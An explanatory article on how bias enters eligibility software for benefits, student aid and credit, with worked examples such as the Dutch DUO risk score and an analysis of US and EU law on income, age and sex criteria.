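# Bias in software that decides eligibility for benefits, student aid and credit, and how the law responds

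## How eligibility software reaches a decision and where bias enters

Governments and lenders use eligibility software to work out who qualifies for a benefit, a student grant or a loan. The software checks facts about an applicant, such as income, age and household size, against a set of conditions and returns an approval, a refusal or an amount. Some agencies accept the result without human review, while others have a caseworker confirm it. Danielle Keats Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that every US state had already automated a significant part of its public benefits administration.

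Eligibility software is meant to treat applicants differently. A benefit for poor households has to turn richer ones away, and a pension has to depend on age, so the law often requires outcomes to differ by income or age. Bias means only a difference that the eligibility rule does not call for, or one that the law forbids even though the rule calls for it.

Suppose a country pays a heating grant to households with a monthly income of 1,500 or less. People aged 67 or over who live on a state pension are exempt from the income test. The rule includes income and age but not sex.

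### From statute to letter

Anna Berg is 70 and lives alone on a state pension of 1,620 a month. Her income is over the limit, but her age and pension exempt her from it, so she should get the grant. The decision depends on several people, most of whom will never see her application.

Parliament set the limit of 1,500 and the age of 67 but did not define "live on a state pension". Agency officials have to settle in the staff policy manual whether the phrase covers someone like Berg, who also draws 40 a month from a former employer's scheme. In California's food aid programme, a state manual likewise turns federal and state requirements into detailed administrative rules, as *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes. These layers of rules sometimes conflict. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code* describes policy teams and developers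 working from "a jumble of potentially conflicting sources".

An analyst then turns the manual into a specification, a list of conditions precise enough to program. For the heating grant it might come down to this:

```
if age >= 67 and lives_on_state_pension:  approve
else if monthly_income <= 1500:           approve
else:                                     refuse
```

Even these lines contain hidden choices that parliament never made. Monthly income could mean last month's income or the average over a year, before or after tax. Age could mean age on the day of application or on the day of payment. If the specification doesn't settle such questions, the programmer picks an interpretation, often without noticing that others are possible. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out that documenting how a program works does not reveal why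 the coder read the legal text in a particular way, and that the problem is worse when a private company wrote the program.

Private companies often build eligibility software. In Colorado, according to Citron, state programmers entered policy into the system's "decision tables", the contractor EDS built the engine that applied them, and caseworkers reviewed the results and issued the decisions. The contractor is now the consulting firm Deloitte, and Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the CBMS* (2025) argues that the state has little hold over it. Deloitte is paid in full even when it misses a service target if it can point to a "pre-existing condition" in the system, and in 2018 Deloitte itself was responsible for identifying the system's existing defects. The Colorado group is not neutral, since it once sued the state over this software, but the Georgetown Center on Poverty and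 Inequality (2026) also reports persistent usability problems for caseworkers and major compliance failures.

The data feeds come next. In the heating-grant system, the program looks up Berg's date of birth in the population register and her pension in the pension office's file, so she does not have to prove either. Someone at the agency chose those sources and decided what should happen when a record is missing. If her pension record is missing and the program treats that as "no pension", it applies the income test and refuses her.

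If the letter she receives gives "income above the limit" as the reason, she has no way of knowing that the income test should never have applied to her. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* notes that in California the notice is often the only publicly visible justification for how the agency applied the rules. For Berg, the code has replaced the statute. *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* (2022) calls the automated version of a policy the "effective" policy because it is the one most citizens experience.

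### Rules engines, scoring models and generated code

The heating-grant program above is a *rules engine*, software that applies conditions written by people. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes such software as "hand-coded" and warns that a system can be hard to understand even when each rule is plain, because thousands of rules may intersect.

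A *scoring model* gives each person a number, and the decision depends on whether that number passes a cut-off. People can set the points by hand, or software can derive them from patterns in past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a statistical model fitted to old child welfare records to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can inspect that model's weights, but even experts cannot trace the logic of larger learned models, so auditors have to test the outputs instead. The heating agency does not need a score to decide who is entitled, because the statute fixes the conditions, but it might well use one to choose which recipients to investigate.

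The newest approach is *code written by a language model*. Staff give the model the policy manual, and it drafts the rules. An ordinary rules engine then applies them, so the difference is in who interpreted the policy and whether anyone reviewed those interpretations. Georgetown University researchers published four experiments with this method in March 2025, announced in the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI*. Having a language model answer applicants directly is riskier. New York City's MyCity chatbot, an example given by Rystrøm and colleagues, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

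### The legal vocabulary

Some laws restrict unequal treatment based on certain traits, called *protected characteristics*, which vary from law to law. For countries such as the US and the UK, *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) includes age, sex, race, religion and disability. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give a similar list for the European Union. Neither list contains income, which is one reason an income limit usually raises fewer legal questions than an age limit.

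A *direct criterion* is a characteristic that the code uses in the decision, as the heating-grant program uses age. A *proxy* is a neutral-looking input that correlates with a protected characteristic. If the agency limited the grant to people with a record of full-time work, the code would not use anyone's sex, but it would refuse more women than men in a country where more women than men work part-time.

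*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic; European law calls it direct discrimination. An early software case occurred at St George's, a London medical school, in the 1980s. A British commission of inquiry found that the school's admissions program could take 15 points off an applicant for having a non-European name, and that it took an average of three points off women. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview as a result, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*.

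*Disparate impact*, called indirect discrimination in Europe, means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Under EU law, an agency can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. American usage is less clear-cut. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* reserves the term *disparate treatment* for intentional discrimination, so even a system that uses a protected characteristic as an input could count as disparate impact.

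A *paired test* runs the code on two applicants who differ in only one characteristic. If Anna Berg becomes Anton Berg, the result should stay the same. If her age changes from 70 to 60, the approval becomes a refusal, which is correct because the statute requires it. The test shows whether a characteristic changes the result, but whether it may do so is a legal question.

### Why simple rules can discriminate

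Software can discriminate whether it uses machine learning or a simple rule, because discrimination depends on how a criterion affects people, whoever or whatever selected it. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had learned from ten years of old CVs to mark down applications mentioning women's colleges or women's sports. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a one-line rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months. The rule is transparent, but it may still shut out women who have taken maternity leave.

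The Netherlands provides a real case. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a score to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while in fact living with their parents. The score had no learned component. Staff could compute it by hand from a points table, as Holstege and colleagues set out:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

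The education factor ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for those in the lower vocational courses. The adjustment could add up to 30 points, mostly for discrepancies in a student's recorded age. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk".

Paired tests on this table are easy to do. A student aged 21 who lives three kilometres from home scores 65 points before the adjustment for type of education. The adjusted score is 52 at university, a medium risk, and 78 in a lower vocational course, a high risk. Age also affects the score. The same student in higher professional education, where the factor is 1.0, drops from 65 to 55 on turning 23 and is no longer in the high-risk band.

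Two students who differ only in migration background always get the same score, because the formula doesn't use it. Yet outcomes for real students differed widely by background, because education and distance from parents acted as proxies for it. Holstege and colleagues used a clustering method to sort the 2014 students into groups. In the group where vocational students and students living near their parents were most common, the formula marked 50 percent as high risk, and an estimated 41 percent had a non-European migration background. In a group made up entirely of university students, the figures were 3 percent and 10 percent. The shares by background are estimates because the auditors had only aggregate statistics on origin, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

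The score covered more than 350,000 students, and the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years. The table was readable, but no line of it looks wrong until someone compares its results across groups. Readable rules are easier to repair, though. DUO could point to the factor of 1.2, while Amazon's engineers had no single rule to delete.

### Four places where bias enters

Official lists of the sources of bias tend to focus on learned models. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued with several other US agencies, lists flawed datasets, opaque models, and developers' mistaken assumptions about how people will use a system. This list is too short for eligibility software because it omits the law the software applies and the checks that follow a decision.

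Sometimes the bias is in the written rule itself, and accurate code reproduces it. In the 1980s researchers turned the British Nationality Act into a computer program. Under the Act a man was "the 'father' of only his legitimate children", while a woman was the mother of all of hers. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum discussed the program in a 1996 paper. According to Knowt's *Bias in Computer Systems Notes*, a student summary of the paper, they concluded that the program was biased because it represented the Act accurately. A programmer cannot remove that bias without departing from the law, so only a legislature or a court can correct it.

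When programmers translate rules into code, they can add differences that no legislature asked for. Citron found that between September 2004 and April 2007, code writers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied pregnant women Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Another imposed income and asset limits on patients with breast or cervical cancer, though neither federal nor state law authorised such limits. At least one mistake favoured applicants, giving food stamps to students who did not work the required hours. In the heating-grant program, if a coder left out the first line, the software would refuse every pensioner with more than 1,500 a month.

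Even a correct program can reach wrong decisions if its data are bad. Michigan's MiDAS system, built to detect unemployment insurance fraud, accused over 40,000 people in two years and demanded repayment with penalties of 400 percent. An audit later found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) lists incomplete data among the causes, along with inaccurate calculations and a failure to separate fraud from innocent mistakes. In Texas, about 100,000 eligible people lost Medicaid through system errors, some because the system never processed the renewal forms they had sent back, according to a federal watchdog's report quoted by Upturn (2024).

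Faults of this kind affect some groups more than others when those groups' records have more gaps. Suppose the pension office files a couple's pensions under the husband's number. The heating-grant program finds no pension for the wife, applies the income test to her, and refuses her if the household is over the limit. The code never refers to sex, and a paired test that changed only her sex would show no difference in the decision.

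An agency also chooses whom to check after it has paid. In the Dutch case, the discrimination arose in the choice of students to investigate, which the risk score guided, and not in the grant condition of living away from one's parents. A skewed choice can also seem justified, because an agency that investigates one group more often will find more violations there, even if its true rate of violations is no higher. DUO's records were not enough to establish the true rates, since only 3,179 of the nearly 300,000 students in the audit had gone through a manual review. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced 61 million euros in compensation. The heating agency could make the same mistake without wrongly refusing anyone, if it sent its inspectors mainly to pensioners because their claims skip the income test.

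## Which income, age and sex criteria the law requires, allows or forbids

Whether software may lawfully use income, age or sex directly depends on the criterion, the program and who makes the decision. The heating-grant program uses age and income because its statute requires them, but the statute does not call for using sex. A different body of law governs the use of age in a bank's scoring model. The equality guarantees of the US Constitution bind governments but not private lenders, whose duties come from statutes.

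### Income

Means-tested programmes need an income criterion, and the law that creates them usually sets it. Under the Food and Nutrition Act, SNAP, the US food aid programme formerly called food stamps, normally admits households with a gross income of up to 130 percent of the federal poverty line. Households that include someone aged 60 or over, or someone with a disability, skip that test and need only pass a test of income after deductions. Software that applied the gross-income test to everyone would therefore break the law. The heating-grant statute combines age and income in a similar way. In student aid, the Higher Education Act makes Pell Grants, the main federal grants for undergraduates, depend on the income of students and often of their parents.

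Applicants can rarely use the US Constitution to challenge an income rule that disadvantages them. In *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland rule that capped a family's welfare grant at about $250 a month, however many children it had. The Court found that the state had a rational basis for the cap, such as encouraging parents to work. Three years later, in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez*, parents challenged a Texas system of school finance that left one poor district with $356 per pupil while a richer neighbour had $594. By five votes to four, the Court declined to give distinctions based on relative poverty the closer scrutiny it gives those based on race. Under the rational-basis standard, a legislature can set the heating-grant limit at 1,500 rather than 1,600 without showing that 1,500 is better.

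Lenders have more choice. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets them score an applicant's total income, score only the reliable part, or ignore income altogether, according to *Rules concerning evaluation of applications* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending. Other rules limit that choice. Regulation Z, for instance, requires mortgage lenders and credit card issuers to consider whether the applicant's income or assets will cover the payments.

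Lenders may look at how much income an applicant has, but US law restricts what they may do with its source. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects people whose income comes from public assistance, such as welfare payments. Regulation B also forbids lenders to discount income because it comes from a pension, an annuity or a part-time job. The difference shows up in a single line of code:

```
income = wages + 0.5 * public_assistance     # not allowed
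income = wages + public_assistance           # allowed
```

The regulation requires lenders to assess the reliability of benefit income from the applicant's own circumstances, so a lender may not discount it on the belief that benefits in general are less secure than wages. If a mother receives a payment for a child who is about to turn 18, the lender may take into account that the payment will soon stop. It may also consider whether it could seize the income after a default. A lender that does not make these checks has to count the income in full.

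The restriction is tighter for statistical models. Regulation B lets them use age as a predictor, on conditions, but does not let them use whether an applicant receives public assistance. A credit scoring model therefore may not include a variable such as `on_public_assistance`, however well it predicts default.

### Age in benefits and student aid

The Constitution gives people little protection against age limits either. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts force a healthy state police officer to retire at 50, again requiring only a rational basis. The protection that exists comes from legislation. The federal *Age Discrimination Act of 1975* bars age discrimination in any programme or activity that receives federal financial assistance, including state benefits agencies and most colleges.

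The Act exempts any programme "established under authority of any law" that provides benefits by age or describes its target group in terms of age. On a literal reading, one age limit in a programme's founding statute might exempt everything the programme does. But the implementing regulations, the eCFR's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Age in Programs or Activities* (1979), exempt only an age distinction contained in the statute or ordinance itself, and only if an elected legislature adopted it. An age limit that agency staff add in the policy manual, or that a programmer adds in the code, is not covered by this exception.

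Suppose a US state ran a heating grant with federal money, and its agency decided on its own to exclude everyone under 25 because it assumed people that age live with their parents. To keep this age limit, the agency would have to meet four conditions.

- The agency must be using age to measure or approximate some other characteristic. It is, since age stands in for living with one's parents.
- The programme must need to measure that characteristic in order to operate normally or to achieve a purpose stated in a statute. This is arguable, because the grant goes to households.
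- Age must be a reasonable way to measure it. That is doubtful, because many people of 23 or 24 rent their own homes.
- Measuring the characteristic person by person must be impractical. Here the agency fails, because the application form already asks who lives at the address.

The agency must prove that it meets all four conditions. The last has probably become harder to meet since 1979, because an agency that can look up an applicant's address, pension and tax record in seconds will struggle to argue that it had to use age as a proxy.

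The regulations' definition of an age-related term covers words such as "children" and "adult" but excludes "student", so a field called `is_student` is not an age distinction. The regulations also ban age discrimination "through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so a state agency remains responsible for an age limit that its software vendor introduced.

The Higher Education Act sets the main age rule for US student aid. A student who turns 24 by 31 December of the award year counts as independent, and the aid formula leaves out the parents' income. Younger students count as dependent unless they meet another condition, such as being married, having served in the armed forces, supporting a child or having been in foster care.

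For the 2026–27 award year, the age cutoff falls between students born on 31 December 2002 and those born on 1 January 2003. If two unmarried undergraduates born on those dates each had no income and parents who earned $150,000, the older could receive a full Pell Grant and the younger would probably get nothing. Software that produced this result in a boundary test would be working correctly.

The line is a crude measure of which students live without their parents' help. A 22-year-old whose parents refuse to pay is still dependent, because a college's aid office cannot override the rule for a refusal alone. It can do so in unusual circumstances, such as abuse or abandonment. If a college had invented the line, it would have to defend it under the four conditions, and it might have to explain why it did not look at each student's finances instead. Because the line is in a federal statute,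 the software has to apply it while allowing the aid office to override it.

### Age in credit

Regulation B has different rules for using age in statistical scoring models than in other credit decisions. A model may use age as a predictor if the model is "demonstrably and statistically sound". To meet that standard, the lender must derive the model from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. The model still may not assign a negative value to the age of applicants who are 62 or older.

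According to the CFPB's official commentary, a scorecard that gives points for age must give applicants aged 62 and over at least as many as the most favoured younger group. If people under 30 get 10 points, those aged 30 to 44 get 25 and those aged 45 to 61 get 40, then applicants aged 62 and over must get at least 40. This applies even if the lender's own data show that they default more often than people in their fifties.

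Some lenders split applicants by age and use a different scorecard for each group. A lender may use one card for people in their twenties and another for everyone else, because the second card covers such a wide age range that the commentary does not treat it as scoring age. A separate card for people over 60 would count as scoring age, and the lender would have to make sure it did not mark them down as a class.

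Under the regulation, any other method of judging applicants is a "judgmental system", even if a computer runs it. A lender using such a system may not base a decision on age itself, except to favour applicants of 62 or over. It may also use age to interpret another fact about the applicant, such as whether the income of someone about to retire will last until the end of the loan. A points table set by hand, like the one the Dutch student finance agency used, would be a judgmental system if a US lender adopted it, so the only points the lender could award for age would be extra ones for applicants of 62 or over.

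Many lenders combine the two approaches by placing a few fixed rules in front of a scoring model. If one of those rules refuses everyone under 21, it violates Regulation B, because it is in the judgmental part of the system and uses age directly. An audit of the model alone would miss this violation. The model itself could lawfully give a 20-year-old a lower score because of age. Lenders may also turn away people too young to sign a binding contract, which in most states means those under 18.

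### Sex in benefits

Until the 1970s, US benefits law often assumed that men earned a family's living and women depended on them. Three Supreme Court cases removed much of that assumption from the law. In each, agencies had applied the written rule accurately, and the rule itself was at fault.

The first concerned Stephen Wiesenfeld, whose wife Paula died in childbirth in 1972. She was a teacher and the family's main earner, with an income of $9,808 in 1970 against his $3,100. When an insured man died, the Social Security Act paid benefits to his widow and the children in her care, but when an insured woman died, it paid only the children. The Social Security office granted a benefit for the baby, Jason, but told Wiesenfeld that he could not apply for one for himself. A widow in his position would have received a benefit equal to the child's, reduced if she earned more than $2,400 a year.

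In *Weinberger v. Wiesenfeld* (1975), all eight participating justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Stephen Wiesenfeld, a widower represented by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had been denied benefits available to widows caring for a child. Justice Brennan's opinion noted that his late wife, Paula, had paid the same social security taxes as a man but received less protection for her family. The government argued that Congress meant to help widows because they had worse job prospects. Brennan found in the legislative record that Congress had wanted to let mothers stay at home with their children, which gave no reason to exclude fathers. He accepted that men were more likely than women to be the main earners, but held that this generalisation did not justify denying Paula the value of her own work.

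Staff turned Wiesenfeld away before he filed an application, so a review of rejected applications would not have revealed the problem. Software can also turn people away before they apply. If an online form offers a benefit only to people who enter "female", the log will contain no refused men for an auditor to count.

Under the rule in *Califano v. Goldfarb* (1977), a widow received survivor's benefits automatically, while a widower had to show that his wife had provided at least half of his support. Hannah Goldfarb had worked as a secretary in New York's public schools for almost 25 years and paid her taxes in full, but her husband Leon, a retired federal employee, could not meet the condition. The government argued that Congress could reasonably treat widows as needier than widowers, partly because of job discrimination against women. The U.S. Supreme Court's leading opinion found that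 the rule was based on dependency, not need. It concluded that Congress had presumed wives depended on their husbands, and that the only justification for doing so was an unverified assumption that paying every widow would cost less than checking whether each had been dependent.

The vote was five to four. Four justices in the majority saw discrimination against working women, as in Wiesenfeld's case. The fifth, Justice Stevens, saw discrimination against widowers and called it the "accidental byproduct of a traditional way of thinking about females". The leading opinion cited *Dandridge* for Congress's wide latitude in dividing up benefits, but it required a classification by sex to serve an important government objective and be substantially related to achieving it, a test that agencies still have to meet.

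*Califano v. Westcott* (1979) concerned the wording of a welfare programme for needy children. The programme had covered families in which "a parent" was unemployed, but in 1968 Congress made it permanent and changed the phrase to "his father". This excluded two Massachusetts couples. The wives, Cindy Westcott and Susan Westwood, had been the breadwinners and had lost their jobs, while their husbands had not worked enough to count as unemployed under the rules.

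The government argued that the rule could not be biased against women, since each refusal affected a man, a woman and a child alike, and that it discouraged fathers from deserting their families to make them eligible for aid. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It found no evidence that Congress had chosen the word "father" for that purpose, or that a father had less reason to leave when the mother had lost her job. Karst (1986), in *Califano v. Westcott*, notes that the justices agreed unanimously on the discrimination but split five to four on the remedy. The majority extended the benefit to families in which either parent was unemployed. Massachusetts had asked to pay only families whose "principal wage-earner" was out of work, which would also have been sex-neutral and much cheaper.

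Some sex criteria are still lawful after these cases. In *Califano v. Webster*, decided a few weeks after *Goldfarb*, the Court upheld a Social Security formula that let women leave more low-earning years out of their average wage than men could. It found that Congress had deliberately adopted the formula to make up for discrimination against women in the job market. A sex criterion in a benefits program therefore needs a documented purpose that it closely serves, and a general pattern in the population is not enough to justify it.

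### Sex in student aid and credit

For decades, US federal student aid had an explicit sex condition. Men, but not women, had to register with the Selective Service, which keeps the list for a possible military draft, before they turned 26 or lose their eligibility for aid. Congress repealed the condition in December 2020 in the FAFSA Simplification Act.

The software took longer to change. The Department of Education (2021) told colleges that the question would stay on the form for the 2021–22 and 2022–23 award years, and that its system would keep attaching codes to the records of men who had not registered. In the first year, the codes still came with a message that the student had to resolve the problem to regain eligibility. Colleges had to ignore both, so following the law depended on staff remembering to do so. The department planned to reword the message for the second year to say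 that no further action was necessary, and to remove the question and the codes for 2023–24.

Some states kept their own requirements that men register with Selective Service, though Illinois dropped its requirement in August 2021, according to the state's student aid commission (ISAC, 2021). Wisconsin still required registration for state grants in 2022–23. Madison College's *State Required Selective Service Confirmation form* defines males as people "assigned the sex of male at birth", so software that took sex from another record could apply the requirement to the wrong people. In Ohio, men must register to get resident tuition at public universities, as the University of Cincinnati's *Selective Service & Drug Penalties for Aid Canceled* explains, so a college there needs one rule for federal aid and another for tuition.

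Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 forbids colleges that receive federal funds from discriminating by sex, including in the aid they award. Its regulations allow a few exceptions, such as scholarships that a donor's will reserves for one sex, as long as the college's aid as a whole does not discriminate.

Credit law is stricter still. Under Regulation B, a lender may not consider sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, even in a statistically sound model, where age is allowed. It also may not use statistics on how likely a group of people is to have children or to lose income as a result.

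The main exception was the special purpose credit programme, which a lender sets up for people its ordinary lending would not reach. Such programmes could reserve loans for women. A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 ended this for profit-making lenders and also removed disparate impact from Regulation B, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), by NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the rule, reports that the rule did not change programmes run by non-profit organisations and that fair-housing advocates have sued to overturn it.

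### Europe

EU law restricts sex criteria in both social security and private services, but it leaves age criteria outside the workplace largely to national law.

Directive 79/7 of 1978 forbids sex discrimination in state schemes that cover sickness, invalidity, old age, work accidents and unemployment. It lets member states keep different pension ages for men and women, along with the "possible consequences thereof for other benefits". Britain tried to stretch that exception to cover a winter fuel grant, which it paid to women from 60 and men from 65, its pension ages at the time. John Taylor, who was 62, challenged the rule. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exception did not cover it, because a single age for both sexes would not have upset the pension system's finances or its coherence with other benefits. If the heating-grant statute exempted women from the income test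 at 62 and men at 67, it would probably fail for the same reason.

Directive 2004/113 extends the ban on sex discrimination to goods and services, including loans, but not to education. It originally let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums where actuarial data showed different risks. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged this exception, and in 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The court reasoned that the directive aimed at equal premiums and that an exception with no end date could defeat that aim indefinitely. It did not dispute that the sexes differ in risk, so, as in Wiesenfeld's case, a criterion could be unlawful even if the statistics behind it were accurate.

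No EU directive bans age discrimination in benefits or in services generally. Directive 2000/78 bans it only in work and vocational training. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending the ban to social protection, education and services, but governments failed to agree on the proposal for more than fifteen years. In consumer credit, a 2023 directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include age, though it lets them offer different terms where objective criteria justify the difference. Outside consumer credit, developers of software used in several countries have to check each country's age rules.

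Finland's law already covered credit, and one case shows how it works. In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender Svea Ekonomi turned him down. He had no record of missed payments, so an outside company's scoring system had rated him by sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* explains that the system gave each group points according to how common bad credit records were within it. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. The applicant would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The lender never asked about his income, the one criterion directly related to whether he could pay.

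In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice as multiple discrimination and backed its order with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. According to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the lender defended its method on economic grounds. The lender said it would appeal but never did, so the decision is final.

In a summary for banks, the financial regulator FIN-FSA (2020) reports that the tribunal considered using sex to be forbidden without exception and using native language particularly reprehensible. Age could be acceptable, mainly for young applicants. The regulator adds that a bank is responsible for its criteria even when it buys scores from a credit rating company.

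Finland's data protection ombudsman later ordered the same lender to change how it processed applicants' data, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The compliance website GDPR Register adds that the ombudsman rejected a fixed upper age limit for credit. American and Finnish law therefore both make it hard for a lender to count old age against an applicant and leave more room to penalize youth, though they do so in different ways.

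### The criteria by programme

The table covers US federal law, and its last column gives the main differences in the EU. "Required" means that a statute mandates the criterion, so software that leaves it out applies the law incorrectly.

| Criterion | Benefits | Student aid | Credit | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | Required in means-tested programmes (for SNAP, the Food and Nutrition Act) | Required for Pell Grants (Higher Education Act) | Allowed with conditions: no automatic discount for public assistance, pensions or part-time pay (Regulation B). Income or assets required for mortgages and credit cards (Regulation Z) | National law sets the means tests |
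| **Age** | Required where a statute sets the age. Otherwise allowed only if the agency meets the four conditions (Age Discrimination Act and its regulations) | Required for the line at 24 (Higher Education Act). Otherwise as for benefits | Allowed with conditions: as a predictor only in a statistically sound scoring model, with no markdown from 62. Any system may favour applicants of 62 or over (Regulation B) | Mostly national law. Allowed with conditions in consumer credit (2023 directive) |
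| **Sex** | Forbidden, unless closely tied to an important objective (Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments) | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions (Title IX). Some states have kept draft-registration conditions | Forbidden (Regulation B), except in some special purpose programmes | Forbidden in state social security, apart from pension ages (Directive 79/7), and in credit (Directive 2004/113) |

### A legal basis for every variable

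A team that builds or audits eligibility software can turn these rules into a routine. For each variable that the program reads, someone writes down the provision that orders or permits its use. If there is none, the team deletes the variable. The Age Discrimination Act regulations contain a model for this. They told federal agencies to make every funded organisation with 15 or more employees carry out a written self-evaluation that would "identify and justify each age distinction", and to have it available to the public for three years. The same exercise works for income and sex. For the heating grant, the record would look like this:

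| Variable | Where it comes from | Provision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `monthly_income` | Tax office | Statute, limit of 1,500 | Keep |
| `age` | Population register | Statute, exemption from 67 | Keep |
| `lives_on_state_pension` | Pension office | Statute, defined in the policy manual | Keep, and note who chose the definition |
| `sex` | Population register, sent with the date of birth | None | Delete |

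The last row shows a typical case in which nobody decided to use sex, but the register sends it along with the date of birth, and a later programmer may find it convenient to use. It is safer to stop requesting the field than to leave it unused in the record. Identity numbers need the same attention because in some countries, including Finland, they reveal the holder's sex and date of birth. If auditors need applicants' sex to test the results, the agency can store it where the decision program cannot read it.

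The entry for each criterion has to name the right kind of provision. A line in a staff manual is not enough for an age limit in a US programme, because regulations bar federal agencies from imposing a new age distinction on the programmes they fund unless they adopt it as a regulation after public notice and comment. Regulation B lets private lenders consider any information that they do not use to discriminate, so most financial variables in a credit model have a legal basis without further research. For lenders, the record matters most for age and for income from protected sources, which they may consider only under certain conditions. The entry should include those conditions so that a tester can check them, for example "Regulation B, scoring model only, no points deducted for being 62 or older" rather than just "Regulation B".

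The entries also need dates. A 2019 record would have correctly listed draft registration as a requirement for federal student aid, but by 2022 the same entry would have led a college to refuse men who were entitled to aid.

A provision that sets a criterion can itself be unlawful. In 1972 the Social Security office could have cited the exact section that excluded Stephen Wiesenfeld because of his sex. Staff who find a sex criterion based on a statute can send it to the agency's lawyers before someone has to sue.

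## Neutral criteria that put a protected group at a disadvantage

A variable can have a sound legal basis and still shut out one group more than another. To decide when that is unlawful, courts in the United States and Europe have tests that cover whether the rule serves a real purpose and whether a milder rule would serve it too. The two tests have diverged in credit since the CFPB removed the American one from Regulation B in 2026.

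### The American test

The American test for such criteria comes from an employment case. Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, required a high school diploma for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. Employees without diplomas who were hired before the requirement were doing the same work well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the requirement was unlawful regardless of the company's intent, because the company could not show that it was related to the work.

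From 1977, federal regulators applied the same idea to lending and called it the "effects test". Suppose a lender's software refuses anyone with an employment gap of more than three months in the past two years. A challenge to that rule would go through four steps.

1. The applicant or regulator identifies the neutral practice. In software this means a particular input or condition, here the employment gap, since a complaint about the lender's results in general is too vague.
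2. They show that the practice has an unequal effect. If women take most of the parental leave, the rule will refuse more women than men. The Supreme Court has held in housing cases that a statistical gap is not enough by itself, and that the challenged policy must have caused it.
3. The lender can reply that the practice meets a legitimate business need. It would have to show from its loan records that people with employment gaps default more often.
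4. The lender still loses if a less harmful rule would meet the need as well. Current income and time in the present job might predict default equally well, or the software could ignore gaps due to parental leave.

Regulation B's former official commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which could lead a lender to reject women more often than men. The rule would probably still be lawful if the minimum had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. Lenders were therefore mainly at risk if they had set the minimum far higher than the loan warranted or had never checked that relationship.

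### The European test and a cleaner's pension

Under EU law, a claimant first has to show that a neutral rule disadvantages far more women than men, or the reverse. The government or company then has to name a legitimate aim unrelated to sex and show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A rule is not necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. In US employment law, the claimant has to identify the less harmful alternative.

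The case of Isabel Elbal Moreno turned on a formula that any rules engine could run. She had worked as a cleaner for a residents' association in Spain for 18 years, four hours a week, and applied for a retirement pension in 2009, aged 66. Spain required 15 years of contributions and counted part-time work in proportion to hours, with a bonus of one half:

```
credited_days = days_employed * share_of_full_time * 1.5
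```

The claimant had worked four hours a week for 18 years. Because that was a tenth of a full working week, the 18 years counted as 656 days, or 985 with the bonus. The pension office added 41 days for a full-time job in 1960 and 336 days for the births of three children, which brought her total to 1,362 of the 4,931 days she needed. The Barcelona court that heard her case calculated that someone working her hours would need 100 years to qualify for a pension of 112.93 euros a month.

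In *Elbal Moreno* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Spanish rule that required part-time workers to contribute for proportionally longer than full-time workers to qualify for a retirement pension. At least 80 percent of Spain's part-time workers were women, and the court found that the rule breached Directive 79/7, which bans sex discrimination in state social security. The government argued that the rule protected the finances of the contributory system. The court accepted that aim but found no evidence that the system needed to exclude people who had paid contributions for years, or that no less burdensome measure would protect it. Elbal Moreno's pension would already have been small because she had worked few hours. In March 2013, Spain's Constitutional Court struck the rule down.

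European governments cannot justify such a rule on grounds of cost alone. In *Roks* (1994), the Court of Justice held that budget concerns may influence social policy but cannot on their own justify sex discrimination.

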